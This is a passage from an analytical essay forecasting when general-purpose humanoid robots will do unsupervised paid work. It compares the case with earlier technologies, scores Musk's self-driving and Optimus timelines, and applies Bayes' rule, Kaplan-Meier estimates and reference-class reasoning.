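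| All three chores | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The rules were strict about completeness but allowed plenty of time. A trial failed if a person had to step in for safety, and the robot had up to three minutes for each towel.

If success at one chore didn't depend on success at another, the robot would complete all three about 17% of the time. It was better at single steps than the table suggests. Folding four towels in a row 62% of the time requires a success rate of about 89% per towel, and the toy result implies about 94% per toy. Sunday Robotics, a rival, reported that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%), a rate at which it would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. Even with this correction, the tests weren't equivalent, because Figure's robot also had to get each towel into a basket within the time limit.

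Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, replied to Figure that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to cope with new places. Nikolai Ensslen, who also builds robot systems, went further and said the results proved that Figure's method does not generalise at all. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports both criticisms and adds that the 30 homes still looked rather like well-lit showrooms. Ensslen sets too high a standard for generalisation. A robot that makes two thirds of the beds in houses it has never entered has learned something that transfers, and the comparison shows that most of it came from recordings of people. But Zhao is right that customers need reliability, because a robot that fails at even 1% of its tasks needs somebody nearby, and this one failed at 44%.

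### Why it might be faster this time

In the 1980s engineers had to program each robot for each job, and the maintainers of XCON had to correct its rules one at a time. Training on the Index recordings improved performance on all three of Figure's chores at once, though none made up more than 1.9% of the recordings. According to 腾讯科技, the new model also matched its predecessor's success rate with half as much task-specific data, even though the predecessor had trained in the place where Figure tested it. Other recent models have cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, and one has folded laundry with a type of robot for which it had no laundry examples. If this continues, each new job will take less work to teach than the last, and a fix for one odd parcel may also work for many others. Of the earlier technologies, only driverless cars have had that advantage in dealing with the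 long tail of rare cases, and only in recent years.

Figure also has an early measured trend, and such trends were the best guide to timing in the defence forecasts that Fye and colleagues studied. The company trained models on four datasets, each twice the size of the one before, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell steadily. The first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. However, nobody has published a similar curve for how often the robot succeeds at making a bed.

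Simulation helps with the rest of the body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance controller that learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. If each ran at normal speed, one hour would produce about 23 years of practice. AI can also speed up the engineering by writing control software and building the virtual environments. According to 极客公园, some robot builders who have seen GPT-6 attempt unfamiliar tasks and correct its own mistakes now expect robots to reason through problems instead of copying recorded movements. This would help most with rare situations, for which there are few recordings to copy, but it can't do much to shorten a test of whether a finger survives a year of use.

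China's supply chains are another advantage. Its factories already make motors, batteries and sensors for electric cars and drones, and humanoids use similar parts. In 2025 Unitree announced a small humanoid for $5,900. The machine-loading robot in Hunt and Hunt's example cost $55,000 in the early 1980s, when a dollar was worth much more. The basic version of Unitree's robot is cheap partly because it has no working fingers, and hands are expensive.

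Finally, factories are a much easier first market than streets, because most mistakes there do little damage and a fence keeps people safe. The buyers are also experienced. Salvador cites an industry count of five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. General Motors had to learn how to run a robot factory by building one, but carmakers today employ people who have run them for decades.

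Together, these are good reasons to expect factory humanoids to arrive with less delay than driverless cars did. The last reason doesn't apply to homes, and cheap parts help a home robot only once it can use its hands safely.

### Brooks on touch and falling

Brooks thinks robot companies are collecting the wrong data. His September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that skilled hands depend on touch, which videos don't record. A human hand has about 17,000 of the touch sensors used for handling things. In one experiment he describes, a person lit a match in a few seconds, but took about four times as long after her fingertips were numbed, although her sight was unaffected. In his view, speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers had spent decades learning how to capture sound and pictures, which they have not done for touch.

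Figure's results came out a year later and count somewhat against Brooks. Training on recordings of people raised its robots' success at folding towels sevenfold, and cloth is hard to handle. Figure's robots do have touch sensors in their fingertips, so Brooks could reply that they supplied some of the touch information the recordings lacked. A robot can also grip a towel too hard without harming it. Nobody has shown comparable results in unfamiliar homes for buttons, keys or wine glasses, where Brooks's argument should hold best. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a robot learned to find its way around cluttered homes from human video alone, which fits his view because navigation doesn't require a sense of touch in the fingers.

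His other objection is that a walking humanoid could fall on someone nearby. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance, and it falls with its full weight when that fails. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size humanoid that is walking. NEO is unusually light at 30 kilograms, but if it toppled from its height of 1.68 metres, it would still release about 250 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from five metres. A 60-kilogram robot of the same height would release twice that. A soft cover spreads the force of the impact, and often nobody will be in the way. But homes may have toddlers, and 1X can't fence off the robot there as BMW did.

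Brooks expects that the useful robots people call humanoids in the 2030s will have wheels, and perhaps other tools instead of five-fingered hands. He has a stake in this prediction because he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. Still, robots could plausibly arrive sooner this way, since a wheeled machine with two arms can do many factory jobs and can stop without falling over. Deciding now whether such a machine counts as a humanoid would make forecasts about humanoids easier to score.

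### Comparing the cases feature by feature

The next table compares the two kinds of humanoid with the earlier technologies. The entries are judgements, and another forecaster might change several of them.

| Feature | Driverless cars | 1980s factory robots | Expert systems | Delivery drones | Factory humanoids | Home humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a serious error | High | Medium | Low for computer orders, high in medicine | Medium | Low behind a barrier | High near children or heat |
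| Long tail | Long | Short in welding, long in assembly | Long | Short on fixed routes | Medium | Very long |
| Human fallback | Remote staff | Workers on the line | The specialist | Remote staff | Workers nearby | Owner or remote operator |
| Narrow domain to start in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only a few chores |
| Approval before service | In some states | No | No | Yes | Not in the US | Not in the US |
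| New hardware | Mainly sensors | Yes | Not essential | Yes | Yes, especially hands | Yes, especially hands |
| Supply of data | Large | Little used | Poor, from interviews | Little needed | Small but growing | Small, and often private |
| Slip ratio | Median of about 2.1 to 2.5 | 1.6 to 2.9 | No comparable figure | About 2 for Amazon, below 1 if Zipline counts | Open | Open |

The long tail of unusual situations is the explanation that best fits the delays. Robots spread earlier in welding than in assembly. Zipline flew blood to hospitals along fixed routes years before Amazon delivered to ordinary customers' gardens. Expert systems worked with Digital Equipment Corporation's known list of parts but failed to handle the many exceptions in medicine.

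Nearly every column includes a human fallback and a narrow place to start, so these features can't explain why one technology was later than another. They are more useful for predicting which part of a technology comes first. The other features match the delays poorly. Expert systems needed no new hardware or approval and still spread much less than their supporters expected. A wrong parts list from the expert system XCON did little harm, but companies found few other problems suited to a program like it. Driverless cars had more data than any of the other technologies and were still late.

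Even the pattern for the long tail is weak evidence. If a forecaster called two of the four earlier technologies late and two not so late, then tossed a coin for each technology on each of the seven features, at least one feature would match the split perfectly, in either direction, with probability 1 − (7/8)^7, or about 61%. A perfect match would therefore mean little, and the long tail isn't a perfect match, because it varies within a technology. Whoever fills in the table also knows how the four cases turned out, and could easily decide that a late technology must have had a long tail. The argument for the long tail rests more on the mechanism, which is that rare situations take a long time to find, than on the four cases.

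The table is better used to choose a comparison for each job. A humanoid that places sheet metal behind a fence has most in common with the welding robots of the 1980s, but it has cameras and much more experienced buyers. A home robot that cooks, climbs stairs and avoids a toddler is closer to a driverless car, with less data and worse hardware. A robot that only folds laundry is somewhere in between. A single forecast date for "humanoid robots" would group all three together, even though they resemble the earlier cases to different degrees.

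## How much weight should a founder's date carry?

Founders' dates may be early for reasons that have little to do with what they know. Founders may sincerely underestimate the work, as most planners do, and people who underestimate it may be more likely to become founders. An early date can also bring in money, staff and customers. Musk knows far more about Optimus than any outsider who compares it with welding robots or driverless cars, but his date may be less valuable as evidence than that knowledge suggests.

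### Optimism, selection and salesmanship

Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that don't exist yet, provides good evidence of sincere optimism among founders. In *Dynamics of Crowdfunding*, Mollick (2014) traced the outcomes of 381 of 471 funded design and technology projects that had promised delivery before July 2012. Only 24.9% had delivered on time, and 33% had not delivered yet, but just 14 projects had issued refunds or stopped answering their backers. A later survey of 47,188 backers, described in Mollick's *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter*, suggests that about 9% of projects never deliver. So most founders who missed their dates were trying to meet them.

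Projects that raised ten times their goal were half as likely to have delivered by any given time as projects that just reached it, probably because a founder who planned to make 500 gadgets and has to make 5,000 needs a different factory. CNNMoney interviewed founders of the 50 best-funded projects of 2012 and found no sign of deliberate overpromising. Founders are unlikely to admit to that, but a first-time manufacturer could easily overlook the problems they described, such as shipping and safety certification.

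Selection can make founders' dates early even if engineers as a group are unbiased. Suppose ten engineers each honestly estimate how long a robot will take to develop, and their estimates are normally distributed around the true answer of six years, with a standard deviation of two years. The engineer with the lowest estimate has the most reason to start a company, because the project looks quickest and cheapest to her. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 2.9 years on average, which gives her date a slip ratio of about 2.

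Experiments suggest that something like this happens. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Camerer and Lovallo had people choose whether to enter a market that could reward only some of them. More people entered when the rewards depended on skill, and the effect was stronger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, apparently because they didn't consider that the other participants had volunteered for the same reason.

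Some companies also announce products early on purpose. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) studied software announced in advance between 1985 and 1995. Of 123 important products, 47% were more than three months late, and the researchers concluded that some companies had used early announcements to discourage competitors. *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) used a game-theory model to show that this can be rational. If only the company knows whether it can release the product, a competitor can't tell a false announcement from a true one and may stay out of the market.

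Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed a product launch date and found that announcing the delay cut a company's market value by an average of 5.25%. But the founder benefits from the date first, and the loss from a delay comes later, if at all.

Tesla had a lot to gain from predicting early dates. In mid-2025 the bank RBC Capital attributed 59% of its target price for Tesla shares to robotaxis, a business that had barely started. Tesla has also sold a package called Full Self-Driving since 2016. Early dates may help with recruitment too, since engineers would presumably rather join a project that is nearly finished, but there is less evidence for that. When investors sued over Musk's timelines in 2023, a judge dismissed the case, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism that nobody should rely on. None of this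 shows that Musk disbelieved his dates.

### Musk's dates for self-driving

The table gives the main predictions Musk has made since 2015, on earnings calls and in interviews, talks and posts.

| Said | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | A car capable of full autonomy in about three years | 2018 | Missed |
| June 2016 | Complete autonomy in less than two years | Mid-2018 | Missed |
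| October 2016 | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls | End of 2017 | Missed |
| May 2017 | Drivers able to sleep at the wheel in about two years | 2019 | Missed |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving next year | 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
| July 2020 | The basic functions of Level 5 | End of 2020 | Missed |
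| January 2021 | A car that drives more reliably than a person | End of 2021 | Missed |
| August 2022 | Self-driving in wide release, at least in the US | End of 2022 | Partly met: every US and Canadian buyer could get the test software, but drivers had to supervise it |
| July 2023 | Full self-driving at Level 4 or 5 | End of 2023 | Missed |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | Some Texas taxis from January 2026; taxis in California still have safety drivers |
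| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Launched on time, with a monitor in each car |
| July 2025 | Ride-hailing for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| September 2025 | No safety driver in the taxis | End of 2025 | About three weeks late, and at first only in a few cars |
| January 2026 | Production of the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel | April 2026 | Met, at a very slow rate |
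| January 2026 | Service in dozens of major cities | End of 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas without monitors by November |

A fuller list has 21 dated predictions by Musk from October 2015 to January 2024. None came true as stated, though one came partly true. People who compile such lists may prefer misses, which would be another case of selection on the outcome. But his promise of a million robotaxis in 2020 would still be a miss if the list included more of his statements.

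Musk's record has improved since the start of 2025. The Austin service opened in the promised month, Cybercab production began on time, and in June 2025 a Tesla drove itself from the factory to a customer's home by the date he had given. He announced each of these no more than five months ahead, and each was largely a matter of deciding to go ahead. Tesla could open a taxi service in June by putting a monitor in every car, but it couldn't simply decide to make the software safe by a certain month. Short notice alone didn't make a date reliable, since in February 2018 Musk said the drive across the country was three to six months away and it didn't happen in that time.

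### Musk's dates for Optimus

The record for Optimus is shorter, and most of it is still open.

| Said | Prediction | Position in December 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Shown in September 2022 | 0.8 |
| April 2022 | Production in 2023, he hoped | First production-quality robots in October 2026 | 2.6 |
| September 2022 | Customers able to order in three to five years | Not yet | At least 1.4 on three years; not due on five |
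| April 2024 | Possible sales outside Tesla by the end of 2025 | Not yet | At least 1.5 |
| July 2024 | Useful robots working inside Tesla in 2025 | Mostly testing and data collection | At least 1.6 |
| January 2025 | Several thousand built, and doing useful things, by the end of 2025 | Only a few dozen made in the second quarter of 2026 | At least 2.0 |
| December 2026 | Volume production around the fourth quarter of 2027, outside deliveries around the end of the year | Not due | Open |

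The only date Tesla clearly met was for a demonstration. Once Musk began predicting production and useful work, his dates slipped by proportions typical of the carmakers.

In about 31 months, the date for outside sales of Tesla's robot has moved back 24 months, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. The stated wait has therefore shrunk from 20 months to 13, and at that rate it would reach zero in the middle of 2031. Two statements are far too few to establish a trend, and in 2024 Musk said only that Tesla might be able to sell the robot by the end of 2025. But the calculation shows how a date can keep slipping while the product gets closer.

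Musk's latest schedule for Optimus includes a milestone that forecasters can check before the robot's large-scale production is due. Tesla expects its AI5 chip, which is meant to make the robots more intelligent, to enter production in the second quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). If the chip is late, forecasters will know about six months before the production date for the robots.

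### What is a yearly promise worth?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a promise should change a forecast:

odds after the promise = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the founder would make the promise if the product were coming on time, divided by the probability that he would make it if it weren't. The ratio is very high for a founder who promises "next year" only when it's true, but it is 1 for a founder who promises it every year, because he would make the promise either way.

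In every year from 2018 to 2025, Musk predicted full self-driving, in some form, by the end of that year or the next. If we generously count the first Austin taxis without monitors, in January 2026, as its arrival, then in seven of those eight years he predicted it when it would not arrive by the end of the following year. Seven years are too few to show that he always would, so a cautious estimate adds two imaginary years, one with a prediction and one without. That gives (7 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2), or about 89%, as the probability that he predicts full self-driving when it won't arrive in that time. The probability that he predicts it when it will arrive can't exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio, the factor by which his prediction should multiply the odds of arrival, is at most 1 ÷ 0.89, or about 1.1.

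The table applies this rule to a forecaster who initially gives a product a 20% chance of arriving in time. The 89% comes from Musk's record, and the other probabilities are invented to show how the rule works.

| Evidence | Probability if the product is coming | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise from a founder who promises every year | 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 22% |
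| A promise from a founder who seldom promises | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| The company removes its safety drivers | 60% | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| The founder who promises every year doesn't promise | 2% | 11% | 0.18 | 4% |

If Musk promises a product every year, the promise carries almost no information, whether he is an optimist or a salesman. The likelihood ratio is near 1, so the forecast should stay about where it was. People who hear a date from Musk and conclude that the product can't be coming are therefore also mistaken.

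A founder's date is still a fair guide to the earliest a product is likely to arrive, because very few of the carmakers' 32 promises came true early.

### Costly acts and awkward admissions

A promise is weak evidence because a company loses little by making a false one. Removing the safety driver is stronger evidence, because a company that does so before its software is ready risks killing someone and losing its permits. A company that knows its software isn't ready will usually keep the driver.

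Accepting liability also shows that a company trusts its system. When Mercedes launched its Level 3 system, it said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused while driving. A company that expected many crashes could not afford that liability. Tesla now sells private owners a product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to stay in charge. The word "Supervised" is better evidence of what Tesla thinks its software can do than any date Musk has given in a decade of promises.

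Companies can weaken these signals. A taxi with nobody in the front seat is weaker evidence if an employee is following in another car, and a company risks much less with 20 such taxis than with 2,000. By 4 December 2026 Tesla had 1,958 robotaxis on the Texas register, more than Waymo had there in November, but registering a car only permits the company to use it. Managers can also misjudge their own software. Cruise, for example, removed the drivers from its cars and lost the whole business after one crash.

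An admission against interest is evidence because a founder gains little by making the product sound worse than it is. Musk's statement that investors shouldn't expect large-scale Optimus sales in 2027 is therefore more informative than his delivery date. General modesty is weak evidence. In July 2023 he predicted that Tesla's software would be better than a human driver by the end of the year and added, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time," but he didn't say what was going wrong. Even a specific admission isn't perfectly reliable, because executives may lower expectations so that they can beat them later.

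Similar tests are possible for humanoid robots. A maker could charge only for completed work, or pay the customer when a robot stops the line. More simply, Tesla could rely on Optimus in its own factories with nobody standing by to intervene.

### Christiano's bets

Forecasters with less to sell than founders can also be too optimistic. Christiano made about a dozen even-odds bets that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023, and he lost them all. He had put the probability at 60% in April 2016, but his estimate had fallen below 50% by 2018. He now thinks someone with the information he had in 2016 should have said 30 to 40%.

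He was closer than the carmakers. Driverless taxis reached their tenth large city in 2026, which gives his original date a slip ratio of about 1.4. When he conceded the bets in 2023, he gave a new median forecast of two and a half years for ten of the 50 largest cities, or early 2026. The slip ratio for that forecast is between 1.0 and 1.3, depending on whether riders on a waiting list count as the public.

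Christiano's dozen lost bets were all on the same event, so they are weaker evidence against him than their number suggests. He had assigned a 40% chance to the event not happening, while a sceptic who gave the event a 10% chance would have assigned 90%. The likelihood ratio in favor of the sceptic is 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25, which is a reason to trust the sceptic only somewhat more next time.

Christiano also reports that most people he spoke to in 2016 thought 50% was too high, and that the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. Their industry was then promising driverless cars for 2020 and 2021. Three people are a tiny sample, and he was looking for people who disagreed with him. But if their view was common, the public dates did not simply reflect what insiders believed. That would make selection and salesmanship more convincing explanations for those dates, and sincere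 optimism across the industry a less convincing one.

### Brooks and his "no earlier than" dates

Brooks mostly predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast is correct even if the event comes late or never happens. A fair assessment therefore has to include how close the event came to that year.

By that standard, his taxi forecasts from 2018 were impressive. He said driverless taxis would not be in ten major American cities before 2025, and they reached that number in 2026. He also said no major city would have even a restricted service before 2021. Waymo opened to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. If the suburbs of a major city count, he was wrong by less than three months; otherwise he was right.

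Critics say Brooks grades his own predictions too generously. About two years ago he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that appear to have happened sooner than he predicted but differ from what people had promised. He wants to count his predictions about these as accurate too. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one reader said that predicting well without lawyering is really hard. Another replied that Brooks was the one "rules lawyering", because his original predictions were clear.

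The complaint is fair about taxis. Brooks's 2018 forecasts said "driverless" and didn't mention remote assistance, and the new category can only improve his score. But the complaint doesn't account for the rest of his record. He recalls that many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic, but several of his dates now look too hopeful. He predicted that no robot would help elderly people wash and get out of bed before 2028, and he now expects one much later, because nobody has reliably demonstrated even one such task. He also predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

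### A joke about London

Brad Templeton, a writer and former adviser to Google's car project, has the most striking success. At a London event in 2013, he predicted that robotaxis would arrive in the city on 22 June 2026. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), he says the exact day was a joke but was based on his real expectations. He calls the forecast spot on because, as the day approached, three companies were waiting for regulators' permission to start.

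Templeton's forecast was a miss by a strict standard, since companies waiting for permission are not yet a service. But it looked so far ahead that the miss hardly matters. If London's service opened a full year after Templeton's date, the slip ratio would be under 1.1. The better reason for caution is that we're discussing this forecast because it turned out well. Many people gave dates for robotaxis in 2013, and at least one of them was likely to be close.

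### The Good Judgment tournament

A crowd's forecasts provide a more complete record than one person's best guess. Kapoor and colleagues describe a tournament in which nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts from July 2017 to August 2018. Eight of its 17 questions were about self-driving vehicles.

One forecasting question was whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018. The crowd initially put the probability at about 75%, then lowered its estimate over the winter and settled at 15%. The organizers resolved the question as Yes on 13 March 2018, which made this one of the crowd's two clear failures.

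The crowd was arguably right. Under the question's background notes, a service for members of Waymo's Early Rider Program would count, even with an employee in the car, as long as nobody was in the driver's seat. Waymo had selected these riders, and even they may not have had regular driverless rides until the summer of 2019.

Resolving the question on the plain meaning of "open to the public" would change the crowd's forecast from one of the tournament's worst to one of its best. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 15% scores 0.72 if the answer is Yes and 0.02 if it is No.

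The tournament's forecasts can also be compared directly with Musk's for a physical product. In July 2017 he said that Tesla could probably build 20,000 of its new Model 3 cars a month by December. The company delivered 1,764 in the second half of the year. Within three months of the question's launch, nearly all the forecasters expected fewer than 50,000 deliveries by July 2018, and the total was 28,394. They did worse when the organizers asked for a narrower range. Most chose 36,000 to 43,000, because they relied on an online tracker that estimated production, and didn't change their forecasts when Tesla published its delivery figures.

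Kapoor and colleagues judge that the crowd of forecasters was optimistic early on in six of the eight questions about self-driving. For example, it gave General Motors a 70% chance of testing a car in New York City by April 2018, but lowered this to about 35% in January and then gradually to zero. The crowd's advantage over a founder was that it usually revised its forecast in response to news.

### Were company leaders right about AI?

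The best evidence against discounting founders' dates comes from recent AI software. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the public both expected much slower progress than occurred. AI researchers came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months' time took six to 18 months.

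Forecasts that underestimated AI were wrong by a lot. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important ones. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast, was close. Todd says events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as it described, which is a slip ratio of only 1.1 to 1.4. A forecaster who had ignored the company leaders and trusted the superforecasters would have done badly.

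Leaders look worse if we grade them strictly by the deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September, and only one had come true on time. One miss came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model had written more than 90% of the company's own code in September. The prediction was therefore about a year late for Anthropic alone, and it may still be unresolved for the world's programmers. Both ways of scoring are reasonable, but five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample.

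Under Todd's rule of thumb, six months in an AI leader's forecast become six to 18, a slip ratio between 1 and 3. The carmakers' median was between 2.1 and 2.5, so AI leaders may have been no more accurate in proportion to the time they allowed. But they were forecasting so few months ahead that a ratio of 3 meant a delay of only one year, compared with ten years for a five-year promise.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result applies to physical machines. Todd scored forecasts of test results, revenue and software use, and a company can give a new model to millions of customers within days. Most of the mathematics and coding scores are closer to demonstrations than to deployment, and even Musk met his date for demonstrating an Optimus prototype. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 were too cautious about most digital tasks but too hopeful about folding laundry and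 building Lego. The forecasts Todd scored also cover one period of unusually fast progress, so their errors may share a single cause.

But sceptics have also expected too little progress from machines once a service was running. Investors and cautious forecasters underestimated how far robotaxis would spread after 2022. Even Musk's dates became more accurate at that stage. In October 2024 he promised unsupervised driving in Texas in 2025, and a few taxis began driving unsupervised there in January 2026, a slip ratio of about 1.05. By then Waymo had shown for four years that a driverless taxi service was possible, and Tesla's software had been driving under supervision on ordinary roads for just as long.

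Optimus is not at that stage, because no company has yet shown that a general-purpose humanoid can do enough useful work without supervision to justify its cost. The late-2027 date is therefore more like Musk's promises of 2016 than the one he made in 2024. The robot's software could improve as fast as the forecasts Todd scored, and Tesla could deliver a few robots on time by choosing an undemanding customer, but neither would make the robot's hands last longer. If Tesla's own factories come to depend on Optimus during 2027, with no engineers standing by, that will be much better evidence for the date than Musk repeating it.

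## How do you turn these records into a forecast?

A labour ministry planning for 2030 needs to know whether robots like Optimus will be doing much work by then, more than it needs the date of Tesla's first delivery. One precise version of that question is how likely it is that, by the end of 2030, at least 10,000 general-purpose robots will be doing paid work for outside customers with no person watching each one. That number is small compared with the five million industrial robots already in operation, but too large for a few showcase factories to reach.

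### What would count

The verdict on driverless cars depended so heavily on definitions that we should fix them here before looking at any numbers. Another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Term | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robot | A mobile machine with at least one arm, on legs or wheels, whose model does at least three different jobs for customers | Welding arms, vacuum cleaners, cars, drones |
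| Outside customer | A business or household independent of the maker | Optimus at Tesla, Atlas at Hyundai |
| Paid work | The customer pays, and uses the robot for ordinary work at least ten hours a week | Research, shows, collecting training data, trials that the maker pays for |
| No person watching each one | One person looks after at least ten robots and steps in only when needed | A remote operator doing the chore, or an engineer standing by |
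| 10,000 | Robots at work in the same week, from all makers worldwide | Robots built, ordered or shipped |

Under these rules, today's total is probably in the hundreds at most. This is a judgement, because few makers publish the data needed to confirm or correct it.

Even the number of humanoid robots built in 2025 is uncertain. Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that makers produced roughly 16,000. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) puts production above 20,000. If analysts disagree this much about how many robots were built, they will disagree more about which ones work without supervision. So the forecast also needs a rule for choosing a figure when estimates differ, such as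 taking the median of the independent estimates published during 2031.

### Multiplying Musk's date by an average

Stretching a promised date by the average slip ratio of earlier promises is a simple but flawed way to forecast, as three examples show. Google's 2012 promise has a ratio of 1.6 if a taxi counts as keeping it. Amazon's drone promise has a ratio of 1.8 if it was due in 2018. Tesla's 2019 robotaxi promise has a ratio of 7, counting the company's own taxis. The average is about 3.5. Musk's date for outside deliveries is about 13 months away, and multiplying that wait by the average moves the date to September 2030, just inside the deadline.

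Without Tesla, the average is 1.7 and the forecast date becomes October 2028. This one case moves the forecast by almost two years, mainly because Tesla promised its taxis within a year. If Musk had promised in 2019 to deliver the same taxis in 2024, the ratio would be 1.4, even though customers would have waited just as long. A promise for later the same year can produce a ratio of 20 or more.

Cruise, Argo AI and Hyperloop One have no final ratio, so the average excludes them. A median would be better, but it still gives a single date instead of the probability we need. That date is also for Tesla's first deliveries, which could be only 50 robots.

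### Keeping the open cases in the count

Medical researchers had the same problem with patients who were still alive when a study ended. In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that counts these patients for the time they were observed. It works equally well for promises if we measure the time until delivery instead of the time until death.

The clock here runs in calendar years past the promised year. At each delay, count the promises that have been followed that far and are still undelivered (n), and the number delivered at that delay (d). The share still undelivered after t years is

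S(t) = (1 − d₀/n₀) × (1 − d₁/n₁) × ... × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

An open case, in which the technology has not yet arrived, counts toward n for each year it has been observed, up to the present. It then drops out and no longer affects the score.

To avoid picking convenient cases, the sample includes every company in the earlier tables that promised a driverless vehicle or transport system of its own, counted once each. There are seven: Google (due 2017), Amazon's drones (2018), Cruise (2019), Tesla (2020), Ford with Argo AI (2021), Hyperloop One (2021) and Nissan (2025). This excludes the Level 3 cars, which need a driver on call, and Uber's air taxis, which would have had pilots at first.

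| Years past the promised year | Still undelivered and followed this far (n) | Delivered (d) | Share still undelivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 6, because Nissan's promise is only a year overdue | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 (Google) | 5/6 = 83% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 (Amazon) | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 67% |
| 6 | 2, because Ford's and Hyperloop One's were due in 2021 | 1 (Tesla) | 67% × 1/2 = 33% |

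The end of 2030 is three years after Musk's date. Of the earlier promises, 17% had come true within three years of their own dates.

Cancelled projects need separate treatment because Kaplan and Meier's method assumes that a case which leaves the count early would have gone on like the others. That assumption is reasonable for Nissan, whose promise is recent, but not for Argo AI, which closed. The table therefore counts the three cancelled projects as undelivered up to today. Removing them on the day they closed would raise the share delivered to 25% after three years and 100% after six, as if every company eventually kept its promise.

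The figures also depend on what counts as delivery. Cruise promised service at scale, which the table treats as undelivered. If the rides Cruise sold in San Francisco in 2022 counted as delivery, the three-year figure would double to 33%.

Seven cases are too few for a precise forecast. If the record is treated as one success in six attempts, it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 64%. That range assumes the cases are independent, but five of the seven are about cars, whose developers struggled with the same technical problem in the same decade.

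### Every forecast needs a reference class

A robot that carries boxes may not follow the same path as a driverless car. Optimus is also a factory machine, an AI product and a Tesla product, and each description gives a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn illustrated it with a fifty-year-old man who has tuberculosis. The man's chance of living to 61 depends on whether an insurer uses the records for men of fifty or for people with tuberculosis.

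The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that relying on personal judgement instead of base rates doesn't remove the need to choose a reference class. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts to base the belief on, and different facts give different answers. He thought every serious account of probability faces the same difficulty. His solution was to treat all probabilities as conditional. There is then no single chance that 10,000 robots will be at work, only one chance given that they belong with driverless cars and another given that they belong with AI software.

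Roth and Tolbert (2025) are more hopeful about people who make many predictions at once. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, they argue that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for these people, but that no purely statistical tool can solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check which ways of grouping them predict well. But humanoid robots will have only one first decade, so a forecaster has to argue for grouping them with particular past technologies.

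Choosing a reference class leaves room for cheating. A sceptic compares robots to driverless cars, an optimist compares them to chatbots, and each accuses the other, usually correctly, of picking the class that gives the desired answer. Forecasters call this reference class tennis. It helps to have everyone write down several classes and give a probability for each before arguing about how similar each one is to robots. They will still disagree, but everyone can see how much the final number depends on that disagreement.

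### Four classes and their weights

The combined forecast is a weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄

Each p is the chance of reaching the target if the robots follow that class. Each weight w is the chance that they follow it, so the weights must add up to 1.

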